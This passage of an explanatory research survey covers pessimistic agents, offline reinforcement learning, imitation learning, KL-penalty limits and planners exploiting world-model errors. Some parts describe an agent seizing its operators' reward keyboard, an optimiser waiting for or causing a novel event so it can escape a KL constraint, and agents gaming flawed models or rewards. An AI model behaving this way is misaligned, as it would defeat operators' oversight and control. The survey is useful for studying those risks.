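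None of the robot's models distinguishes a crossing at high water from any other, so none is a doom model for that event. Its predictions are accurate until the first time it is in charge at high water, when it crosses. The robot may have noticed that its mentor takes the road at high water, but from its models it would conclude only that the mentor earns less on those days.

The record also becomes less informative over time, because the agent keeps to actions with a precedent, and the mentor sets fewer new precedents as the agent calls less often. The agent stops calling when its models predict no gain from the mentor, and they can predict this whether they are right or wrong. A falling number of calls therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned its environment.

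### The same effect in offline learning

Pessimism is also standard in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions until it is deployed. Most methods penalise actions that the data don't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use a two-armed bandit to show how this penalty can make an agent perform worse.

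Arm 0 pays off half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. Ni and colleagues trained an *ensemble* on it, a group of models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The models agreed about arm 0 but disagreed about arm 1, where the measured uncertainty was about ten times as large.

Each agent then had 100 pulls. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty pulled arm 0 every time, whatever arm 1 was worth. A Bayesian agent, trained to maximise its average reward across the ensemble with no such penalty, tried arm 1 for a while before settling on an arm. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when arm 1 was worse, and much better when arm 1 was better.

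A simple rule shows why the gains and losses are so unequal. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls, and arm 0 alone would give it about 50 rewards. It pulls arm 1 ten times, stays with it if it gets at least six rewards, and otherwise goes back to arm 0. If arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time, the agent collects about 47 rewards in total. If arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent collects about 90. The worst case is that arm 1 never gives a reward, and then the agent loses only five rewards on average because it gives up on arm 1 after ten pulls.

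Removing the penalty for uncertainty helps only if some of the agent's models predict a high reward from arm 1. AIXI has no such penalty, but the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a dogmatic prior can still keep it on any arm whose reward is above zero.

Ni and colleagues turned the Bayesian approach into a practical algorithm, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 standard datasets from simulated robot tasks. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 an expert's.

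| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking, running and hopping (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects with a robotic arm (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1* |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9* |

*Best rival that also uses a learned world model.

NEUBAY set a new best average on seven datasets, three by a statistically significant margin, but a pessimistic method beat it on average in every group. The kind of data made a large difference. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

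The Bayesian agent did well on the bandit, even though that data also had very narrow coverage. But a bandit agent can learn about an unknown arm by pulling it a few times, and a bad pull has no lasting effect. A robot has to predict long sequences of movements, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the ensemble represents uncertainty about these sequences poorly when coverage is narrow.

The fairest test of pessimism added penalties to NEUBAY and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, about the same with small penalties, and 57.4 with the largest. Heavy penalties made performance significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. On one dataset from a hopping robot, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied by dataset.

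NEUBAY is somewhat cautious too, because it cuts off a simulated plan when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by the agent's performance in the true environment, which is common practice. An agent with only its dataset couldn't do this, since the dataset doesn't contain the results of untried actions.

### The case for leaving these errors alone

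An agent that wrongly believes an action to be ruinous doesn't take it. As long as it can keep avoiding the action, it only misses out on some reward. The robot on the road gives up 0.27 per trip but loses no parcels in the river. If the doom model had been right, a single test would have lost the robot everything it could have earned afterwards. Cohen and Hutter's first theorem also limits the missed reward. In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, so the people who deploy it end up no worse off than if the mentor had kept the job.

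There are also tests we wouldn't want an agent to run. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that receives its reward from human operators and has two models of that reward, one in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that finds both plausible would expect little reward from doing so, because under the first model it would be penalized for leaving the operators dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and don't claim it is conclusive.

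How much the missed reward matters depends on what we compare the agent with. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári (2025) compared two rules for bandit agents that start with a dataset and then keep learning by acting. The pessimistic rule judges each arm by the low end of the plausible range for its reward, and the optimistic rule uses the high end. Neither rule was better in all conditions, but pessimism had an extra advantage when they measured performance against the policy that had collected the data. An operator who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than current practice can therefore accept leaving a good arm untested more easily than an operator who wants to find the best arm.

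Ni and colleagues argue against pessimism as a universal principle, but even they suggest restoring the penalties in safety-critical settings.

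## What does an agent that imitates its mentor leave untested?

A pessimistic agent still has to predict where its actions will lead, but an imitator can instead do what it predicts its mentor would do. In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, engineers record the mentor at work and train a policy to predict the mentor's action in each recorded situation. This policy is a mentor-model, so it needs no reward and no world model.

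Recordings of a mentor test an imitating agent only in situations the mentor got into. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver don't show how to steer back from the edge of the road. An agent that imitates the driver could match every recorded action and still be unable to steer back.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned driver makes the wrong choice on 1% of steps while it is in the lane. One wrong choice takes it onto the verge, where every choice it makes is wrong. On average, it makes about 0.5 mistakes on a 10-step drive and about 37 on a 100-step drive. A longer drive gives it more chances to leave the lane and more time to make mistakes afterwards.

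Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on this effect, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let *ε* be the clone's error rate in the mentor's situations, *T* the number of steps, and *J* the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \;\le\; J(\text{mentor}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

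In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, *T*²*ε* is 100, which is the maximum possible cost over 100 steps, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the mentor label situations that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the mentor's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
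3. Ask the mentor what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

If the final policy has error rate *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the mentor takes over immediately afterwards. When the mentor can correct any mistake at a cost of 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 1, compared with at most 100 for the clone. When a mistake can send the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than the clone's.

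A cloned policy needs a 1% error rate only in the lane, while a policy trained with DAgger needs it on the verge as well. Collecting labels on the verge requires letting a half-trained policy drive there. Researchers still use DAgger, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to agents built on language models.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the performance gap between a clone and its mentor can also grow only linearly with *T*. Their result for deterministic mentors needs the standard logarithmic training loss, a candidate policy that matches the mentor exactly, and a single policy used at every step. They found that under those conditions, DAgger-style labelling can't do better without further assumptions. But this result is about how many demonstrations a clone needs. If we know only that a clone errs in 1% of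 the situations its mentor encounters, the gap could still grow quadratically.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that if no candidate policy matches the mentor, the guarantees for learning from recordings alone must include a measure of coverage. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors with continuous actions such as steering angles can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though sufficiently spread-out demonstrations prevent this.

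### Low error, failed task

Engineers usually check a clone by measuring its *validation error*, its prediction error on demonstrations they held back from training. Those demonstrations also come from the mentor, so they cover the same situations as the training data.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared validation error with results from 930 trials on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest validation error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its starting position.

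Held-back demonstrations could not reveal that failure, because the person demonstrating always started moving. But the recordings began with a short pause, when staying still was the correct prediction. A policy that has learned this may stay still, see the same picture again, and stay still again. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The validation errors had given no sign that this would help.

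The ranking across policies is partly unfair because Cowling scored some policies on predictions much further ahead than others. SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> had the same prediction length, and with 200 demonstrations their validation errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11). But SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π<sub>0.5</sub> in 73%. Among trials in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. So validation error was a fair guide to performance on the part of the task that the demonstrations covered.

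A better error score can make the same demonstrations more useful for predicting a policy's success. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted errors only at the moments that decide the task, such as the grasp, and allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success went from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. They don't claim that the score can replace trials on the robot.

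### Asking when the mentor-models disagree

DAgger's mentor has to label every state the learner visits. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that asks its mentor only when it is unsure. They wanted it to work in a world that never restarts, where one mistake can be impossible to undo.

Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor. At each step, it finds the lowest probability that any of the top-weighted models assigns to each action, and takes the action with that probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to choose.

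Suppose the parcel robot has two plausible models of its mentor. One predicts that the mentor will take the bridge with 90% probability and the road with 10%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The robot takes each route with the lower of its two probabilities, 60% for the bridge and 10% for the road, and asks its mentor on the remaining 30% of trips.

As long as the true mentor-model is among the imitator's top models, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to take a given action on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this very probably holds forever if the imitator considers enough models, and that the probability of it asking for help falls towards zero. They also simulated a travel agent with about half a million candidate mentor-models. The imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a decision. It never lost a client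 in 20 runs.

Disagreement among plausible models reveals an error only if some of them don't make it. Suppose the mentor crosses only at low water, on 70% of days, and all the robot's mentor-models leave out the water level. The models that survive all predict a crossing with about 70% probability, so the robot hardly ever asks the mentor, and it crosses on 70% of high-water days. Since it learns only from the mentor's choices, it also collects little further data that could show the pattern. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the true mentor-model is among the agent's models, but acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.

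Agreement also says nothing about whether the mentor is right, so a good bridge that the mentor avoids stays untested here too.

### An optimiser tied to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they may penalise its KL divergence from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty gives little protection against a capable optimiser, even if the imitator is excellent.

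If a mentor never presses a certain button, a sensible imitator that has seen a limited number of demonstrations might still give pressing it a probability of 1%. The imitation is good by the usual measure, because the mentor's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor. An agent that always presses it diverges from the imitator by only 4.6 nats.

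Imitators have to be least certain in new situations, and the proof exploits this. For any mentor-model and any event that hasn't happened yet, another model on the list makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts that the mentor will do whatever earns the most reward. Like the doom model, this copy loses no weight relative to the original before the event. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the copies keep about a millionth of the originals' weight. An agent that pursues near-maximal reward after the event then has a divergence of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, over the rest of its life.

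An optimiser can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before, or cause one, and then act in a way no mentor would. This agent benefits from a hypothesis it has never tested, whereas the pessimistic agent was safe because it guarded against one.

More demonstrations barely help. Some simple events will happen for the first time as demonstrations accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

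They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation and also served as the imitator for an agent that played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens (word fragments) long, with a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from Mixtral.

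With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, so the agent earned half the maximum reward each time. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence but couldn't stay silent on every turn. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

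Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent had therefore probably moved further from people than from Mixtral, though this rests on a guess about the training data. The experiment also doesn't test the argument's claim that behaviour can be simple because it earns the most reward, since the silence was simple for other reasons. And the theorem is about an idealised imitator that no computer can run. The experiment does show that an agent can switch to a simple pattern and stay within a fairly tight limit, because the switch adds little divergence from Mixtral.

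The paper's claim that all leading language models use this kind of penalty is out of date. Developers now sometimes leave it out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected to the whole approach because people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to a mentor limits how far an agent can surpass the mentor.

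They propose limiting how far the optimiser can diverge from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator very probably never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so this also limits divergence from the mentor. The imitator would give pressing the button a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence would let the optimiser press it. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and the guarantee again requires the true model of the mentor to be among the candidates.

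*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related rule that is easier to run. The system draws an output from one of several models and tends to reject it if some of the others assign it a low probability. In the strictest version, an output to which two models assign 10% and a third assigns 0.1% is accepted about 1.5% of the time. If the system rejects every draw, it abstains. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model cautious instead, and reports that training then worked better without the KL penalty.

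### Exploring where the agent can recover

Some imitators learn a world model so that they can practise in simulation and need fewer real trials. Many penalise situations where the model is uncertain, as offline methods do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, point out that if the same cautious policy collects the data, the model stays uncertain about those situations. They prove that a small average error in the situations a policy visits puts no limit on the error in situations it doesn't visit, including those it might reach after a mistake.

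Their method, RECON, trains two policies that share one world model. The main policy, the only one used after training, imitates the expert and avoids uncertainty. The explorer seeks uncertainty, but mainly where the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. To judge this, RECON simulates five steps of the main policy from where the explorer would end up. A classifier then checks whether any of the last three steps looks about as expert-like as the main policy's usual behaviour. The explorer acts for 150 of the 500 steps in a training episode, in bursts of ten.

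The closest competing method, CMIL, trains its policy towards the same cautious objective but uses that policy to collect all the data. The table compares the two methods on simulated tasks, with scores for the first two tasks and success rates for the rest. Delayed actions are a disturbance that neither agent encountered in training. The last column gives the change in the world model's error when it predicts 15 steps of expert behaviour.

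| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed actions | RECON, delayed actions | Model error, RECON against CMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 | −20% |
| Walker | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 | −17% |
| Drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% | −21% |
| Faucet | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% | −7% |
| Handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% | −24% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% | 0% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% | 0% |
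| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% | −38% |

Chen and colleagues also tested both agents with noisy actions and with altered physics. Across the 32 comparisons, RECON did better in 25, tied in 2 and did worse in 5. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gains on Walker, Faucet and PointMaze are large. When the explorer sought uncertainty without regard to recovery, results got worse later in training, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze.

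RECON's estimate of where it can recover comes from the world model it is trying to correct. If the model wrongly predicts an easy way back from a state, the explorer may go there and get stuck. Getting stuck does little harm in a simulation that restarts after each episode.

On PointMaze, Chen and colleagues also measured how well each agent's model predicted the agent's own training record. RECON's error was 25% higher than CMIL's because its record held more unfamiliar situations. RECON reached the goal in every trial and CMIL in 41% of them, so CMIL's lower error does not show that it had the better model.

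## Why do planners seek out the errors in their models?

An imitator stays close to the situations its data cover. A planner compares many policies inside its world model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, even when that policy leads outside those situations. It therefore tends to pick policies whose reward the model overestimates, even if the model overestimates rewards no more often than it underestimates them.

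### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose the parcel robot has to choose among ten equally good routes. Its estimate of each route's value has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The robot takes the route with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error because the routes are equally good. On average, it overrates this route by about 1.5. With 100 routes it overrates its choice by about 2.5, and with 1,000 by about 3.2.

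Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It weakens when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 for this second case because of an error in its simulation model.

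Planners usually compare far more than ten options. A robot with four possible moves at each step has 1,024 five-step plans and over a million ten-step plans. Many of these plans share steps, so their errors are partly the same, and the curse is milder than it would be for a million separate estimates.

Errors also tend to be larger where the robot has little data. Suppose it has 100 equally good routes. It has driven 90 of them often, and its estimates for those have a standard error of 0.25. It has hardly driven the other ten, and for those the standard error is 1. One of those ten then gets the highest estimate about 95% of the time. With more routes in the same proportions, that percentage would be higher.

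The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. If the routes' true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the robot should halve the difference between each estimate and the average route. With 100 routes, the highest estimate is about 3.5 above average and that route's true value is about 1.8 above, so halving removes the bias. But this works only if the robot knows how large its errors tend to be, and it is least likely to know that for routes it has hardly driven.

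Evaluating the chosen policy in the model that selected it doesn't expose the model's errors, since the same errors count in the policy's favour again. The practice is still common. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade, and all but two had estimated the benefits of a policy with a model fitted to data. A fair evaluation needs fresh data on the actions the new policy would take.

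### An agent trained in a simulated game

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), which uses a scenario from the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They used these recordings to train a world model to predict a compressed version of the next image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

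In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the model's monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also had access to the model's internal state, which is a bit like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

They made such tricks harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much.

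| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents had near-perfect scores in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model. Anyone who picked the agent with the highest score in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find out that 1.15 was the best setting.

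*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game", but not every row of the table shows an agent finding a loophole. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the model couldn't switch to a future that contained a fireball. The agent didn't need to search for an error, and it had no danger to learn from. The trick with the disappearing fireballs is a better example of an agent finding an error by searching.

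### Reversed rankings

These scores show that a model can badly overrate a policy. For a planner, though, what matters is whether the model puts policies in the wrong order. *Model exploitation* has had several meanings, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, proposes an exact one. Let *J*(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

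$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

Under this definition, a model can be inaccurate without being exploitable. If the robot can only take the road every time or the bridge every time, and its model gives the bridge 70% instead of the true 90%, the bridge still ranks above the road at 60%. In the first example, the model gave the bridge 90% instead of the true 20%, and that error reverses the order.

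With a larger set of policies, reversals are almost unavoidable. The main theorem covers any set that contains some policy along with every small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, a model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true environment does must reverse at least one pair, unless the model or the true environment gives every policy the same value.

Two rankings can differ without any reversal, as when a model rates two policies as equal but one is better. The theorem is therefore not circular, because it rules out models whose only mistakes are such ties.

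A reversal arises easily, as happens if the robot can also take a ferry. The true success rates are 60% by road, 75% by ferry and 90% by bridge, and the model is right except that it gives the ferry 80%. It still ranks the three routes correctly. But the robot could also choose at random, taking the bridge on 60% of trips and the road on the rest, which succeeds 78% of the time in both the model and the true environment. This mixture is better than the ferry, but the model ranks it lower. The reversal does no harm, because the planner would take the bridge every time.

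The proof uses tiny changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's true value but lowers its value in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the set, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that the rankings are then identical. This last step works because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so the values in one small region determine the values everywhere else.

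The theorem still applies if the planner considers only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It does not apply to some finite sets of policies, such as the robot's two fixed policies, but the paper found no simple condition that guarantees a finite set is an exception.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

A reversal matters only if the planner acts on it and does much worse as a result. The paper therefore also defines a model as ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one performs better by more than ε in the true environment and the other performs better by more than ε in the model.

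Large reversals of this kind depend on two quantities. One is the model's worst error, δ. For a single situation and action, the error is the largest gap between the probability that the model gives to any set of next situations and the true probability, and δ is the largest such error over all situations and actions. The other is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead still count. If each step's reward is worth a fraction γ of the previous step's, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no ε-exploitation is possible up to an effective horizon of

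$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

When ε is 1, the most the agent can earn in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model whose worst error is 1% is safe for 11 steps, and one with a worst error of 0.01% is safe for 101. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a worst error one hundredth as large.

The bound is tight, so a model with very small errors can still be badly wrong about policies beyond this horizon. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 per trip for as long as it survives, with an effective horizon of 100 trips. The road is safe, and each bridge crossing has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, but the robot's model swaps these risks. None of the model's predictions is off by more than one percentage point, and the robot would survive 20 crossings in a row 82% of the time. But it expects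 a total reward of 100 from the bridge and about 50 from the road, when the true values are about 50 for the bridge and 100 for the road.

An agent can't work out its own safe horizon from its record, because δ covers every situation and action, including those it has never tried. The results also assume that the number of situations is finite and that the agent can always tell which one it is in.

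### How often do planners exploit their models?

The theorems show that reversals exist, but not that planners often find the damaging ones. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, looked for exploitation of model errors and were surprised to find little. Their method, MBPO, trains a policy on many short simulated runs, each starting from a situation the agent has really been in. In the best version for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the runs lengthen from one step to 15 during training.

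On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model closely matched its real returns. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. Janner and colleagues think the short runs explain this, because errors have few steps to build up. Runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the agent to learn well.

"When to Trust Your Model", which introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), measured how a model's error changes when the policy changes but the model doesn't. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, as expected if a model is less accurate in situations its data doesn't cover. It grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. MBPO limits this error by repeatedly collecting data with its current policy and retraining the model.

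Worst-case formulas can greatly underestimate how well such a system performs. Taken literally, one of Janner and colleagues' own bounds implies that the model should not be used at all. Yet on a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a similar result for a more recent planner. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. The agent planned 15 steps ahead and replanned after every action, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that both the short horizon and the frequent replanning helped keep the differences small.

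This is thin evidence, since it comes from one task and 30 test episodes. Spieler and Behnke built this version of their planner on an older agent called Dreamer, and it averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on that task. The planner also had little opportunity to exploit errors in its model, because it considered five candidate plans at a time and improved each with a single small adjustment. An older planner in the comparison evaluated 1,000 plans in each of ten rounds. When Spieler and Behnke gave another version of their planner a longer horizon or more rounds of improvement, it performed worse on some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

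Both tests compare the predicted and actual returns of the policy the planner chose, so they can reveal that the model's prediction was too high. They can't reveal a reversal in which the prediction is accurate for the chosen policy but too low for a better one, as with the robot that never crosses the good bridge.

### Asking people which simulation looks real

Agents can also get evidence about an action without anyone taking it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated runs and asking which is more realistic. Even someone who couldn't solve a maze can tell that a run is unrealistic if the agent passes through a wall.

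The wording of the question matters. People asked which run does the task better might choose the one that passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner. Training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

The method turns each answer into a lesson for the world model. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the outcomes in run A. The model's predicted chance that a person will find A more realistic than B is

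$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(A)-\ell(B))}}$$

If the model assigns A's outcomes 100 times the probability of B's, it predicts that people will choose A 99% of the time. If people choose B instead, training raises the probability of B's outcomes relative to A's.

One answer carries little information. A model trained from scratch on these answers needed about a million of them to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts with a model already trained on data, and most of its questions are about runs that start in situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that exploitation is concentrated in those situations. The table gives the percentage of steps in a maze that the model predicts correctly, before and after 1,600 answers.

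| Maze size | Before | After questions about random situations | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, but questions about random situations made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions can overwrite predictions that were already right.

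In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers instead of a person, so it made no mistakes and could detect errors that a person might miss. The experiments measured the accuracy of the models but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting their errors. RENEW also seldom asks about an error that all its models share, a weakness it has in common with the imitator that asks for help when its mentor-models disagree.

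### Failure with a perfect model

If the trouble came only from errors in the world model, a perfect model would end it. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator in offline methods that penalise uncertainty, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties become zero and the methods turn into the same algorithm. The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, a leading method of this type. Each figure is an average over three datasets, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The last two columns are for RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

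| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with a perfect model. That fits the results on Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets, but performance on HalfCheetah dropped only a little.

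The cause lies in how these agents judge situations beyond the end of a simulated run. Besides its world model, the agent learns a *value function*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training repeats three steps:

1. Start from a recorded situation and simulate a fixed, small number of steps.
2. For each simulated step, reset the value of the action taken to the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

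$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

3. Change the policy so that it prefers actions with higher values.

Some situations are so far from the recorded ones that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a run. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The agent never tries an action from them, so they appear in the formula as *s*′, the next situation, but never as *s*. Their values therefore affect the values of other situations but are never corrected themselves.

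The initial errors in these values can be overestimates or underestimates. But the third step steers the policy towards the overestimated ones, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the value function. The second step then spreads the overestimates to other situations, so each new round of training starts from values that are already too high.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simple world where the agent moves around a flat surface, again with a perfect model. The agent improved for the first 25 rounds of training. It then began to aim for places it had never acted from, and after round 160 its performance collapsed. Under its final policy, the agent ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the total, the agent learned the task.

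RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Their estimates differ most for edge-of-reach states, so those states get low values and the agent has no reason to seek them out. RAVL applies the pessimism of earlier offline methods to the value function instead of the world model.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties mostly worked by accident. A model's uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so penalising uncertainty also discouraged agents from visiting those states. They acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. In domains that are harder to model, agents exploiting the model's errors could be a bigger problem, and both kinds of penalty might be needed.

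Short simulated runs, like those in MBPO, give model errors few steps in which to build up, but they also create edge-of-reach states. Longer runs create fewer of these states but give errors more steps in which to build up. MBPO can start its runs from new situations as it collects more real data, but an offline agent has to keep starting from the same fixed set.

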